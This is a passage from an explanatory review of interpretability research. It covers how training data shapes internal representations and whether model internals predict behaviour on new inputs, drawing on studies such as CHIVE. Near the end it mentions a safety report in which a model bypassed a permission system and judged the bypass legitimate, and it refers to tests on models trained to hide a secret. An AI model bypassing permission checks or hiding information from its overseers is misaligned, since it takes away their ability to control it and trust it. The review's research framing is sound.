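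Scale is the other obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain nearly everything about a network with one layer and one task. An attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku explains the choice of a single token. A long mathematical proof contains thousands of tokens, so fully explaining how a model found one would require far more than a good graph of its last line.

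## Tracing internal structure back to the training data

A complete account of how a model computes an answer doesn't explain why training produced that method and not another. Sometimes researchers can find the reason in the data. The data then explain why an internal structure formed, and the structure explains how the model gets its output. Simon and colleagues hope for a similar partnership between the theory of training and the study of model internals, comparing the two fields to physics and biology. But each explanation needs its own evidence, because a model may have a structure that it doesn't use for the task in question.

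### Why the months form a circle

Language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle. The activations for January lie next to those for February and December, and opposite those for July. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this circle from how often the months appear near each other in text.

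Their proof is about word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Such a model learns only from pairs of words. For each pair, it compares how often the two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

association ≈ log [p(both words, near each other) / (p(one word) × p(other word))]

Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March are as closely associated as June and August. For example, if a month's association with itself is 64, in arbitrary units, and the number halves with each month of distance, January's row in the table of associations, from January to December, is 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. February's row has the same numbers moved one place to the right, with the last 32 moved to the front, and each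 later month's row is shifted from the previous one in the same way.

If you multiply a table like this by a wave, you get the same wave back, only larger. To see why, place the months 30 degrees apart and give each one the cosine of its angle as a value. Now take a month at angle A, multiply each number in its row by the value of the corresponding month, and add up the results. The months that come *d* places before and after it have the same association, c, and together they contribute

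c × [cos(A + 30°d) + cos(A − 30°d)] = 2c cos(30°d) × cos A

Each contribution is therefore cos A times a factor that is the same for all months. With the numbers above, the total is 127 cos A. The same calculation with sines gives 127 sin A.

Training a word embedding approximately amounts to finding the patterns that the table enlarges most and using them as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its factor. One pattern, with a factor of 189, has the same value for every month, so it doesn't affect how they are arranged. Next come the cosine and sine waves that complete one cycle a year, with a factor of 127. Waves with two cycles a year have a factor of 63, and faster ones have less. Apart from an overall scale, the two main coordinates of a month are therefore

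√127 cos A and √127 sin A

which is a point on a circle. The twice-yearly waves bend the circle into a saddle, and earlier researchers had already seen this shape in three-dimensional plots.

The assumption is roughly true of English Wikipedia, where the association between two months depends mostly on the interval between them and falls off about exponentially. Embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of it put the months on a circle, and so does Gemma 2 2B, an open language model with two billion parameters. The same theory predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't repeat, and a rough map for the US states. Both appear in the embeddings and in Gemma. In the embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars. The theory doesn't predict these kinks because it treats all years alike, whereas Wikipedia has a great many articles about the war years.

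"May" doesn't fit well on the circle of months in the word embeddings, because it is also a verb. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the prompt is only "May", but it fades across the model's layers when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". Counts of word pairs don't explain this correction, which depends on the context.

### The circle without its most obvious evidence

Karkada and colleagues then removed the statistics that seemed to produce the circle. In their table of word associations, they set every association between two months to zero, as if months appeared near each other only by chance, and recomputed the word embeddings. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they did not edit the text or retrain a language model. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

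Other seasonal words made this possible. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". December and January therefore appear near similar words, even if they never appear together. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. Misra and Mahowald's models similarly learned much of the pattern in "a beautiful five days" from other constructions.

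If a thousand words are seasonal, the table of their associations has a million entries, and only 144 of them link one month to another. The yearly wave runs through all million entries, so setting those 144 to zero hardly changes it. The length of the embeddings also matters. According to the theory, embeddings with as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary would reproduce every entry in the table, including the zeros. These embeddings had 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so they could keep only the strongest patterns, which many words share.

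### Adding months without the circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. The model has a circle of months, but it doesn't get the answer by turning halfway round it. This differs from the small network that learned addition modulo 113, which added numbers by converting them into angles.

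The researchers copied the relevant part of the model's activity from "6 + 8 =" into month questions, and the model answered "February". Such transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. When they copied from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum or, oddly, the sum plus 100 over 60% of the time, and it never gave a month. The transfers also showed that on some month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it to a month.

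Llama uses the same 28 neurons for plain addition and for calculations with weekdays and hours, such as what time it will be four hours after 13:00. The researchers could not reliably find a circular representation of the answer at the layer where Llama combines the two numbers. It appeared several layers later.

Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle can therefore be right without explaining how Llama answers the question. The statistics of month names account for the circle in Llama, but the model does the sum with a method it also uses for ordinary numbers.

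### Common facts and simple maps

A model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" after many layers of calculation. For some kinds of fact, researchers can approximate nearly all of this calculation with a linear map. They multiply the activations for the musician by a fixed table of numbers and add a fixed list of numbers, and the result is close to the activations that produce the instrument. The same map takes Cat Stevens to the guitar. To test whether the map captures something the model uses, they use the map to calculate an edit to the Miles Davis activations that should change the answer to "guitar", then check whether it does.

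In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why this works for some kinds of fact and not others. They counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as a country and its largest city, appeared in the same stretch of training text. The average count for a kind of fact had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the edits worked. Counts of either half alone were weaker predictors. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a model reached that count early or late in training.

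When a company publishes a model but not its training data, the relation can also be useful in reverse, to estimate how common a name was in that data. Merullo and colleagues used OLMo to fit a program that makes this estimate partly from how well the linear map works for the name. On GPT-J, its estimate was within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a program that used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities of its answers. Some estimates were far off, such as 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, when the true number was 2,817.

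This evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the frequencies and retrained the models. A linear map isn't necessary for recall. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average in the training data. How the model recalls these facts is still unknown.

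### Heads that continue a pattern

Researchers have tested the effect of data on internal structure more directly for induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the context and A appears again, the head makes B more probable. For example, if a story introduces Orla Vantongeren and later reaches the word "Orla" again, the head makes "Vantongeren" more probable. It finds what followed "Orla" last time by using records from another head in an earlier layer, which attached to each token a record of the token before it. Because the induction head copies from the prompt, it works even for a name that is nowhere in the training corpus. Many researchers think in-context learning depends on such heads.

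Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training text that produces certain attention heads. They adapted the influence function to estimate how a passage changes one head's behaviour instead of the probability of an output. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads normally form. Skipping the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating those passages made them form sooner. Skipping or repeating the same number of random passages had almost no effect.

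Many of the most influential passages were highly repetitive, such as XML (a markup language full of recurring tags), LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics) and database records. One passage was "Aczg" repeated many times, which a developer might well discard as junk. The influence of these passages makes sense, because a model that can continue a repeated pattern will predict such text much better.

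The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in these passages and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding the generated text strengthened the heads by 10% to 16%. For the largest model, patterns found with the smallest model worked better than patterns found with the largest, so the heads seem to be strengthened by the repetition and not by anything specific to one network.

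In-context learning got worse when Chen and colleagues hindered the heads' development and better when they promoted it. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the first 50. The experiment's results are stronger evidence than the correlations in earlier work, but repetitive text may also teach a model other ways to use earlier tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible.

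The heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the researchers skipped the influential passages or repeated them. The heads kept developing even when the researchers skipped a random 95% of the passages during the critical period. No small set of documents is therefore the source of induction heads. Nearly all text contains some repetition, and the most influential passages contain more of it, which affects when the heads form. The origin claim is still true here, but the data responsible are spread across the whole corpus.

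Chen and colleagues also applied their method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They examined the passages it ranked highest but did not retrain the models, because that would have cost too much.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Some regularities don't appear in pairs. For example, a source might write two random digits, each 0 or 1, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeat the process. Knowing one digit doesn't help predict any other, so a table of pairs contains nothing useful, even though the first two digits together determine the third.

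To predict a source like this, a model has to work out where the source is in its process. Take a simpler source that repeats 0, 1 and then a random 0 or 1. If an observer joins partway through and sees 1, then 0, either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, or the reverse. These are equally likely, so the next digit has an even chance of being 0 or 1, just as it did before the observer saw anything. But the observer now knows that the next digit isn't the random one. An observer who remembered only the chances for the next digit would lose this information and make worse predictions later.

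The observer's probabilities for the possible positions are called a belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply belief in Shanahan's sense. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sources of this kind and compared their activations with an ideal observer's belief states. For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal, and a linear map from the activations reproduced it. For the source with the matching digits, distances between activations closely followed distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed distances between next-digit predictions much less closely (0.31). Training on next-token prediction therefore produced activations that recorded more than the next token.

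Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers use these belief states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tested this in a transformer trained on sequences from interacting agents. The paper replaced the transformer's belief state about one agent with a belief state from a different sequence, and concluded that the transformer had learned how belief states determine the next token rather than simply memorising the predictions.

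Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same structure in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from a hidden process, and the researchers had invented most of the processes for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear probes could recover the belief states from the activations, with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers inserted a different belief state, the predictions shifted to match it. The corpus is unlikely to have contained these processes, so the structure must have come from the prompt, as with "cruck". This is close to what one would expect from Xie and colleagues' theory of in-context learning.

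The result is weaker than the high scores suggest. Qwen3.5-9B, the model the researchers studied most closely, typically predicted about as well as a rule that considers only the last four or so letters. The researchers also chose processes with little randomness and distinctive belief states. They could not establish whether the extra information in the belief state affects predictions beyond the next letter.

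Ordinary text has no known hidden process to compare a model with, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added one. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents, and at every token pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. Jerpelea ordered the eight directions in a ring, and about once every 20 tokens the current direction changed to one of its two neighbours. The text still looked natural. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. A probe of the new model's activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma.

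The new model had also arranged the eight directions in a ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted its activations best. Jerpelea trained a control model on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and the true order fitted that model's activations no better than most others. The two corpora had the same eight directions, each lasting equally long on average, so the difference must come from the order of the directions. The study of the months lacked this kind of retraining test.

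The effect was modest, though. The ring accounted for 38% of the variation between the eight directions and wasn't visible in a plot of the two main dimensions. An early plot showed a clear ring, but it was misleading because the activations just after a change still carried traces of the previous direction. That direction was always a neighbour, so these traces alone would produce a ring. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the text before the first change in each document.

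### Larger models and longer computations

The theory of belief states covers more than pairs of words, but it is hard to apply to real language. Shai and colleagues tested sources with three to five hidden states. They point out that a belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than a model's activations. The model would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet predict what the model would keep. Researchers also couldn't calculate the ideal belief state to compare with the model's.

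Counts of word pairs are easy to calculate even for a huge corpus, but they leave out context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) separates the average effect of attention over a corpus from its effect in a particular context. The average correlates strongly with word co-occurrence, which may be why pair counts predict so much about large models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the pair-counting theory from circles and maps to categories and their members. But an average over the corpus doesn't describe how a model combines information in a particular context, as it does when it goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

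None of these studies traces a computation with several steps, such as the route through Texas, back to its training data. Chen and colleagues give a few examples of training passages that seem to have shaped individual features, the units from which researchers build attribution graphs, but they did not retrain a model to check them. To trace the route through Texas, researchers would have to retrain a model large enough to learn it, with and without the suspected data, and test whether the route changed.

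## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

The circle of months and the route through Texas explain things that models already do. People usually also want an explanation to help them predict what a model will do with an input that nobody has tried. Explanations based on training data and those based on internals can both be tested by writing down a prediction and then running the model. McCoy and colleagues' data-based explanation did fairly well on this test, since they correctly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse on rare ciphers than on common ones.

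Barez and colleagues give a simple measure of how much an explanation helps:

utility = p(correct prediction with the explanation) − p(correct prediction without it)

Suppose people can predict the model's answer 70% of the time from the prompt alone, and 75% of the time when they also have a diagram of the circuit. The diagram's utility is then five percentage points. A true, detailed explanation can still have zero utility if people could already guess what it contains.

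Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should have to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. They imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. Sentences like those in the data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, but a sentence about a female doctor could. Lee and colleagues rate four common families of interpretability methods and find that none yet produces claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

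### Two rules for parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately created this kind of ambiguity. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using training examples that fitted two different rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones.

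The string `())(()` separates the two rules:

| String | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total ends at 0, so the counting rule accepts the string. But the total falls to −1 at the third symbol, a closing parenthesis with no earlier opening one to match, so the nesting rule rejects it. The training data contained no strings like this. Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())()`, and half satisfied neither, like `()))`. A model could therefore get every training string right with either rule.

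All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, roughly as the nesting rule requires. The rest fell in between.

No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, while two-layer models usually leaned towards it and three-layer models varied the most. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 followed neither rule on unfamiliar strings and accepted any that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on that test for familiar strings, because it gets many of them wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early in training.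 In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data shifted a model's rejection rate on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

The models all trained on the same strings, so this is an example of the non-identifiability that Reizinger and colleagues described. Here, researchers could look inside hundreds of models for signs of which rule each had learned.

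### What the attention patterns predicted

The models produce their answer at a marker that ends the string. Li and colleagues looked at how much weight each attention head gave, at that marker, to each earlier parenthesis. Some heads separated the positions where the running total was negative, such as the third symbol in `())(()`, from all the others. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They could check this without unfamiliar strings, because the total also goes below zero in familiar ones like `()))`.

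Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the unfamiliar strings. The lack of such a head was less informative, since about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings didn't have one.

The researchers tested the predictors on models they had not used to fit them. They calculated each predictor's AUROC, which is how often it would rank a random nesting model above a random model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

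| Information used | New models, settings seen before | New models, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had seen other models with the same settings, the settings were the best guide, and looking inside the model was unnecessary. The last column is a slightly unfair test of the settings. The models in each test group shared the same depth and weight decay and differed only in chance factors and the number of heads per layer, which hardly mattered, so the settings were bound to predict poorly. But this makes the scores of 0.73 and 0.75 more interesting, because the attention patterns distinguished models that could not be told apart by their identical data or nearly identical settings.

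Some of these heads made models follow the nesting rule less closely, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Li and colleagues found this by making every head spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols. Models with heads that always favoured the negative positions then followed the rule less closely, as expected if those heads helped carry it out. But models with a more common type, called sign-matching heads, followed it more closely. Sign-matching heads favour the negative positions only when the whole string ends below zero, and otherwise favour the rest. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

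This reversal depends on classifying the heads by what they did on the unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently than they did on familiar ones. When the researchers classified the heads on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so anyone who tested it only on those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

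Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters, which learned to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the one in the main clause, so a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main-clause auxiliary to the front. These two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

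The researchers looked for attention heads that attended substantially to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of the 59 models that had one, 76% mostly moved the correct auxiliary in the new sentences, modestly more than the roughly two thirds of all 79 models implied by the published figures. It is slightly surprising that the pattern predicted anything, because the main auxiliary is also the first one in the familiar sentences, so attending to it would be just as useful under the wrong rule. Removing the pattern changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

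A sign can therefore be useful for prediction without being part of the mechanism, much as red hair, an example Li and colleagues mention, is linked to how people respond to painkillers. But such a sign is useful only after it has been checked against many models whose behaviour is already known, and someone with one large model can't do that.

### Checking answers after the input changes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer a given question correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used five tasks: naming the person mentioned only once in a sentence, saying whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter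 books.

Earlier research had described at least part of the mechanism for each task. In the city task, for example, the model first determines the country and then outputs it. The researchers used activation patching to locate the activity that encoded the country. They then used this activity in two ways.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether an answer came from the usual mechanism. Suppose the model answers "Vietnam" to an unusually worded question. The researchers take the activity that normally encodes the country and copy it from that run into runs on ordinary questions that the model answered correctly. If the model then answers "Vietnam" to those questions too, the activity did encode Vietnam, and the researchers predict that the original answer is correct. If the answers vary, the model probably got "Vietnam" in some less reliable way. The other method, value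 probing, takes less computation. The researchers train a probe to identify the country from the activity on ordinary questions, then treat its confidence on a new question as the chance that the model is right.

They compared these methods with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, and with probes trained on other activity to predict correctness directly. On familiar questions, several methods did well. The researchers then changed the questions in ten ways that lowered accuracy without changing the task. These are some of the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is again guessing:

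| Change to the questions | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency symbol | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names written in Chinese | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Example cities all in Suriname | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Distracting extra option in the exam | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

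Simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent. Probes trained to predict correctness also generally did better when they used the activity that carried the relevant variable. When both example cities in the prompt were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and its confidence predicted correct answers as well as simulation did, at 0.93. When the examples were from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% and confidence predicted correct answers much less well, but simulation still scored 0.93.

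So knowing a mechanism can help predict a model's behaviour where its confidence doesn't, but someone has to find the mechanism first. Simulation had no advantage on familiar exam questions, which range from law to algebra and may have little in common besides their format. The changes made the questions unusual for the task, but not necessarily for the training data. Huang and colleagues defined unusual inputs this way partly because researchers often can't see the training data. Their results therefore don't directly show what happens in contexts that a corpus lacks.

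### Anthropic's test on ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had selected because its mechanism was known. Their system, CHIVE, finds surprising behaviour and tests what causes it. It first runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 replies to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags anything unexpected. It then edits the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A separate language-model judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

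In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, about a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, usually by treating `max` as the highest possible result. When CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only one of 30 replies was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

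The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. A second model then read the original prompt and reply and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features, each with a short label. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims:

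| Model making the predictions | Prompt and reply only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, with more calls to the tools, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

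The tools helped in at least one case. Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated this idea throughout the explanation and never mentioned decompiled code, which correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. In another case, Gemma was asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch and looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predicting model wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

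The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the reader could already see. The reader needed the connection between them, which the natural-language autoencoder described for only three of 479 true claims. Such tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a secret, because a hidden word stands out if it is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt already, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

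Some of the causes that interpretability tools find are in the training data. The natural-language autoencoder's developers had published four examples of causes it helped them find, including a set of faulty training examples that paired English prompts with replies in other languages, and a problem the model had memorised with the wrong answer. Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A capable reader can therefore often guess an explanation that involves training data, but someone still has to confirm it.

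### Why the results differ

The researchers were predicting different things, with different information:

| Study | What they predicted | What they could see inside the model | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which rule a small model would follow on unfamiliar strings | Attention on familiar strings | Training settings |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether an answer to a changed question was correct | Activity on that question, with interventions | Confidence and other activity |
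| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change a behaviour | Activity on the original prompt, without interventions | A strong model reading the prompt and reply |

CHIVE's comparison is by far the most demanding, because a strong language model can read the input and spot a misleading parameter name, which a confidence score can't do. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a stronger model could have judged the answers by reading them. It surely could for many of their questions, such as whether a price falls within a range, which anyone who can do the task can check. Their method would be most useful for questions that no available reader can answer.

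In CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues also didn't allow interventions, the kind of evidence on which simulation depends. The correct answer was itself the result of an intervention, so a predictor allowed to intervene could have come close to just running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching, and they did not test attribution graphs, which are meant to supply the missing connections. They also don't know the highest possible score, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

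In their blog post about the study, the researchers discuss what it means for Anthropic's safety reports, which use such tools to support statements like "the model saw its bypass of a permission system as legitimate." That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it seen this as illegitimate, which is a claim about a different situation. The researchers recommend treating causal claims like this as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them.

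### Evidence for larger models

Other recent studies have found internal signals that add information beyond the model's output. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes can predict whether a model's answer is correct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with AUROC scores of 0.80 to 0.94. Methods based on the model's output scored 0.44 to 0.64, because the model stated the misconceptions confidently. On ordinary factual questions, the probes' advantage mostly disappeared.

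*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) comes closer to predicting behaviour in advance. The paper tested 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model was trained to label some subjects according to facts it already knew about them, then had to label the rest. For example, if the labels depended on a city's country, a model might learn them for Lyon and Osaka and then have to label Nice. A linear probe's accuracy at reading the original facts before this training strongly predicted the model's accuracy on the remaining subjects afterwards. In one case the probe also predicted the model's mistake, as the model gave "snail" the label that matched the probe's wrong answer.

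Other advantages over reading the text have been less stable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than predicting behaviour. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than classifiers that saw only the words. On requests by different writers, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and for one model it was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted which tasks a model preferred better than a method based on the task descriptions did, and its advantage grew on new topics.

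The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) requires competitors to use a model's internals to predict whether, having solved an olympiad problem, it would also solve altered versions. This is close to what a user of the new mathematical models would want to know. In the organisers' trial with a model of 8 billion parameters, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty was 7.5 points on the first figure and 10 on the second, so the probe was barely better than guessing. These were starting points for competitors to beat, so better methods may well exist.

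Researchers can also predict behaviour without explaining it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a reasoning model to read one of the model's solutions and predict how often the model would repeat its answer, or which parts of the question the answer depended on. These forecasters beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same solutions, with less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation. They did worse when their training started from random parameters instead of the model's own, so what the model had learned was useful for predicting it, though the forecasts don't explain how.

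Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Each predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so a model's ability to predict itself doesn't mean that it has special access to its own workings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) predicts a model's decisions from its answers to questions about probabilities, without looking inside the model. The predictions carried over to new settings better for more capable models, because their answers were more consistent with their decisions.

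Internal methods therefore improve predictions on some specific questions about models with up to 27 billion parameters, mainly when researchers know which activity to look at. For the everyday behaviour that CHIVE examined, they don't yet add anything to careful reading by a strong model. The largest commercial models may be different, but none of these studies tested internal methods on one.

None of them tested an explanation from training data in the same way either. Researchers could adapt CHIVE for this test, using OLMo and its public training data. The predicting model would search the data for text resembling the prompt before judging each edit, and the researchers would check whether it scored higher than it did with the prompt and reply alone.
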